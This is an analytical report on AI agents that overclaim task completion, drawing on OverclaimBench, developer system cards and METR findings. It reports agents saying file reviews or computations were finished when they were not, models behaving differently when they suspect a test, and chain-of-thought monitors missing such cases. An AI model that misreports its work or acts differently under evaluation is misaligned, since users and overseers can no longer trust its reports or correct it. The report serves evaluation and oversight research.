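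OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after introducing this training. In OverclaimBench, they left 219 file reviews incomplete and explicitly claimed that 106 of them (48.4%) were complete. In total, 93.6% of the 219 reports were misleading because they either made that claim or didn't mention the gap.

These figures show that a large problem remained after the training, but not that the training had no effect. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3 or a version of GPT-5.6 without the training, and the rate might have been higher without it. The models also differ from o3 in many other ways, which could have hidden an improvement or produced one.

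The tasks differ too. An impossible task has an obstacle the model can report, such as a missing file, whereas in OverclaimBench the agent could have finished the review but stopped early. A model could learn to report broken tools and still not mention files it never opened.

Comparing GPT-5.6 with models from other developers doesn't settle the question either. The nine other models in OverclaimBench explicitly claimed a complete review in 55% of their incomplete runs, slightly more often than GPT-5.6, but their reports were misleading less often, at 75%. This would fit GPT-5.6 having been trained in a way that discouraged explicit false claims without encouraging disclosure. But the difference could also reflect writing style or harness, and the other developers may have used similar training.

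Rewarding admissions of failure can also backfire, because an agent that earns the reward whenever it gives up may give up on tasks it could have completed. Developers can discourage this by mixing solvable tasks with impossible ones, but a model might learn to tell them apart and be more honest on the impossible ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on a set of extremely hard hacking problems, when Astra reasoned about how it would be graded, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. This suggests that models can suspect this kind of test, though it doesn't show that Astra was less honest on other tasks.

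### What developers and evaluators measure

AI companies now report on false completion claims in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had a new model replace the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used another model to label the replies. In these simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, misrepresented its completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The simulated rates for different kinds of misbehaviour also typically differed from those in real traffic by a factor of 1.5.

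For coding work by its own staff, OpenAI lists overclaiming among the behaviours that are mostly of low severity, but one of its examples could have done real damage. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had simply been given the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest rate in the card's chart of misbehaviour was about 0.25% of coding tasks. That chart focuses on serious misbehaviour, so it is weak evidence of how common ordinary overclaims are.

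The Astra card, published in September 2026, reports larger improvements. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI later ran slightly updated versions of both tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were nearly 8 and nearly 16 times those of GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI had chosen the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that its own products use to prevent it. The tests are therefore better evidence of the newer models' greater honesty under these conditions than of how often users will receive a false report.

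Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models also include scores for "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, describes a related test from the card for Claude Fable 5. Models had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary in 65.2% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

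But in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs. Both results can be right, because a failing test appears in the session that the model has to summarise, whereas no error message appears when an agent leaves a file unread. A developer that tracked only the summary test would conclude that it had nearly solved the problem.

Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's recent models and more often follows instructions to lie. This finding concerns false claims that a developer asked for, so it may not apply to an agent's unprompted reports about its own work.

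According to Smyth and colleagues, a METR report covering February and March 2026 documented agents that had fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly, and found more cheating on METR's hardest tasks. These cases don't show how often agents falsely claim to have completed a task, but the link with difficulty matters because users often can't easily check the hardest work themselves.

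### When a monitor gets weaker

Monitors for false reports can also become less reliable from one model to the next. Some of them read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When tools failed or a coding task was impossible, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol more often treated the fault as temporary or planned to disclose it, but then sometimes presented unverified work as finished. OpenAI found that a monitor that read only the reasoning therefore missed more of these cases.

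In one of the most encouraging results for Astra, OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, the level that usually includes overclaiming, in 13.62% of Astra's attempts and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is harder to interpret because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and the same card reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

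Some of the decrease in flags may therefore come from a weaker monitor or from better behaviour when the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, so a monitor can apparently lose accuracy even when no one trains a model against it. OpenAI could find out how much Astra's reports improved by taking a random sample of both models' attempts, including unflagged ones, and comparing each final report with the files the model changed and the tests it ran.
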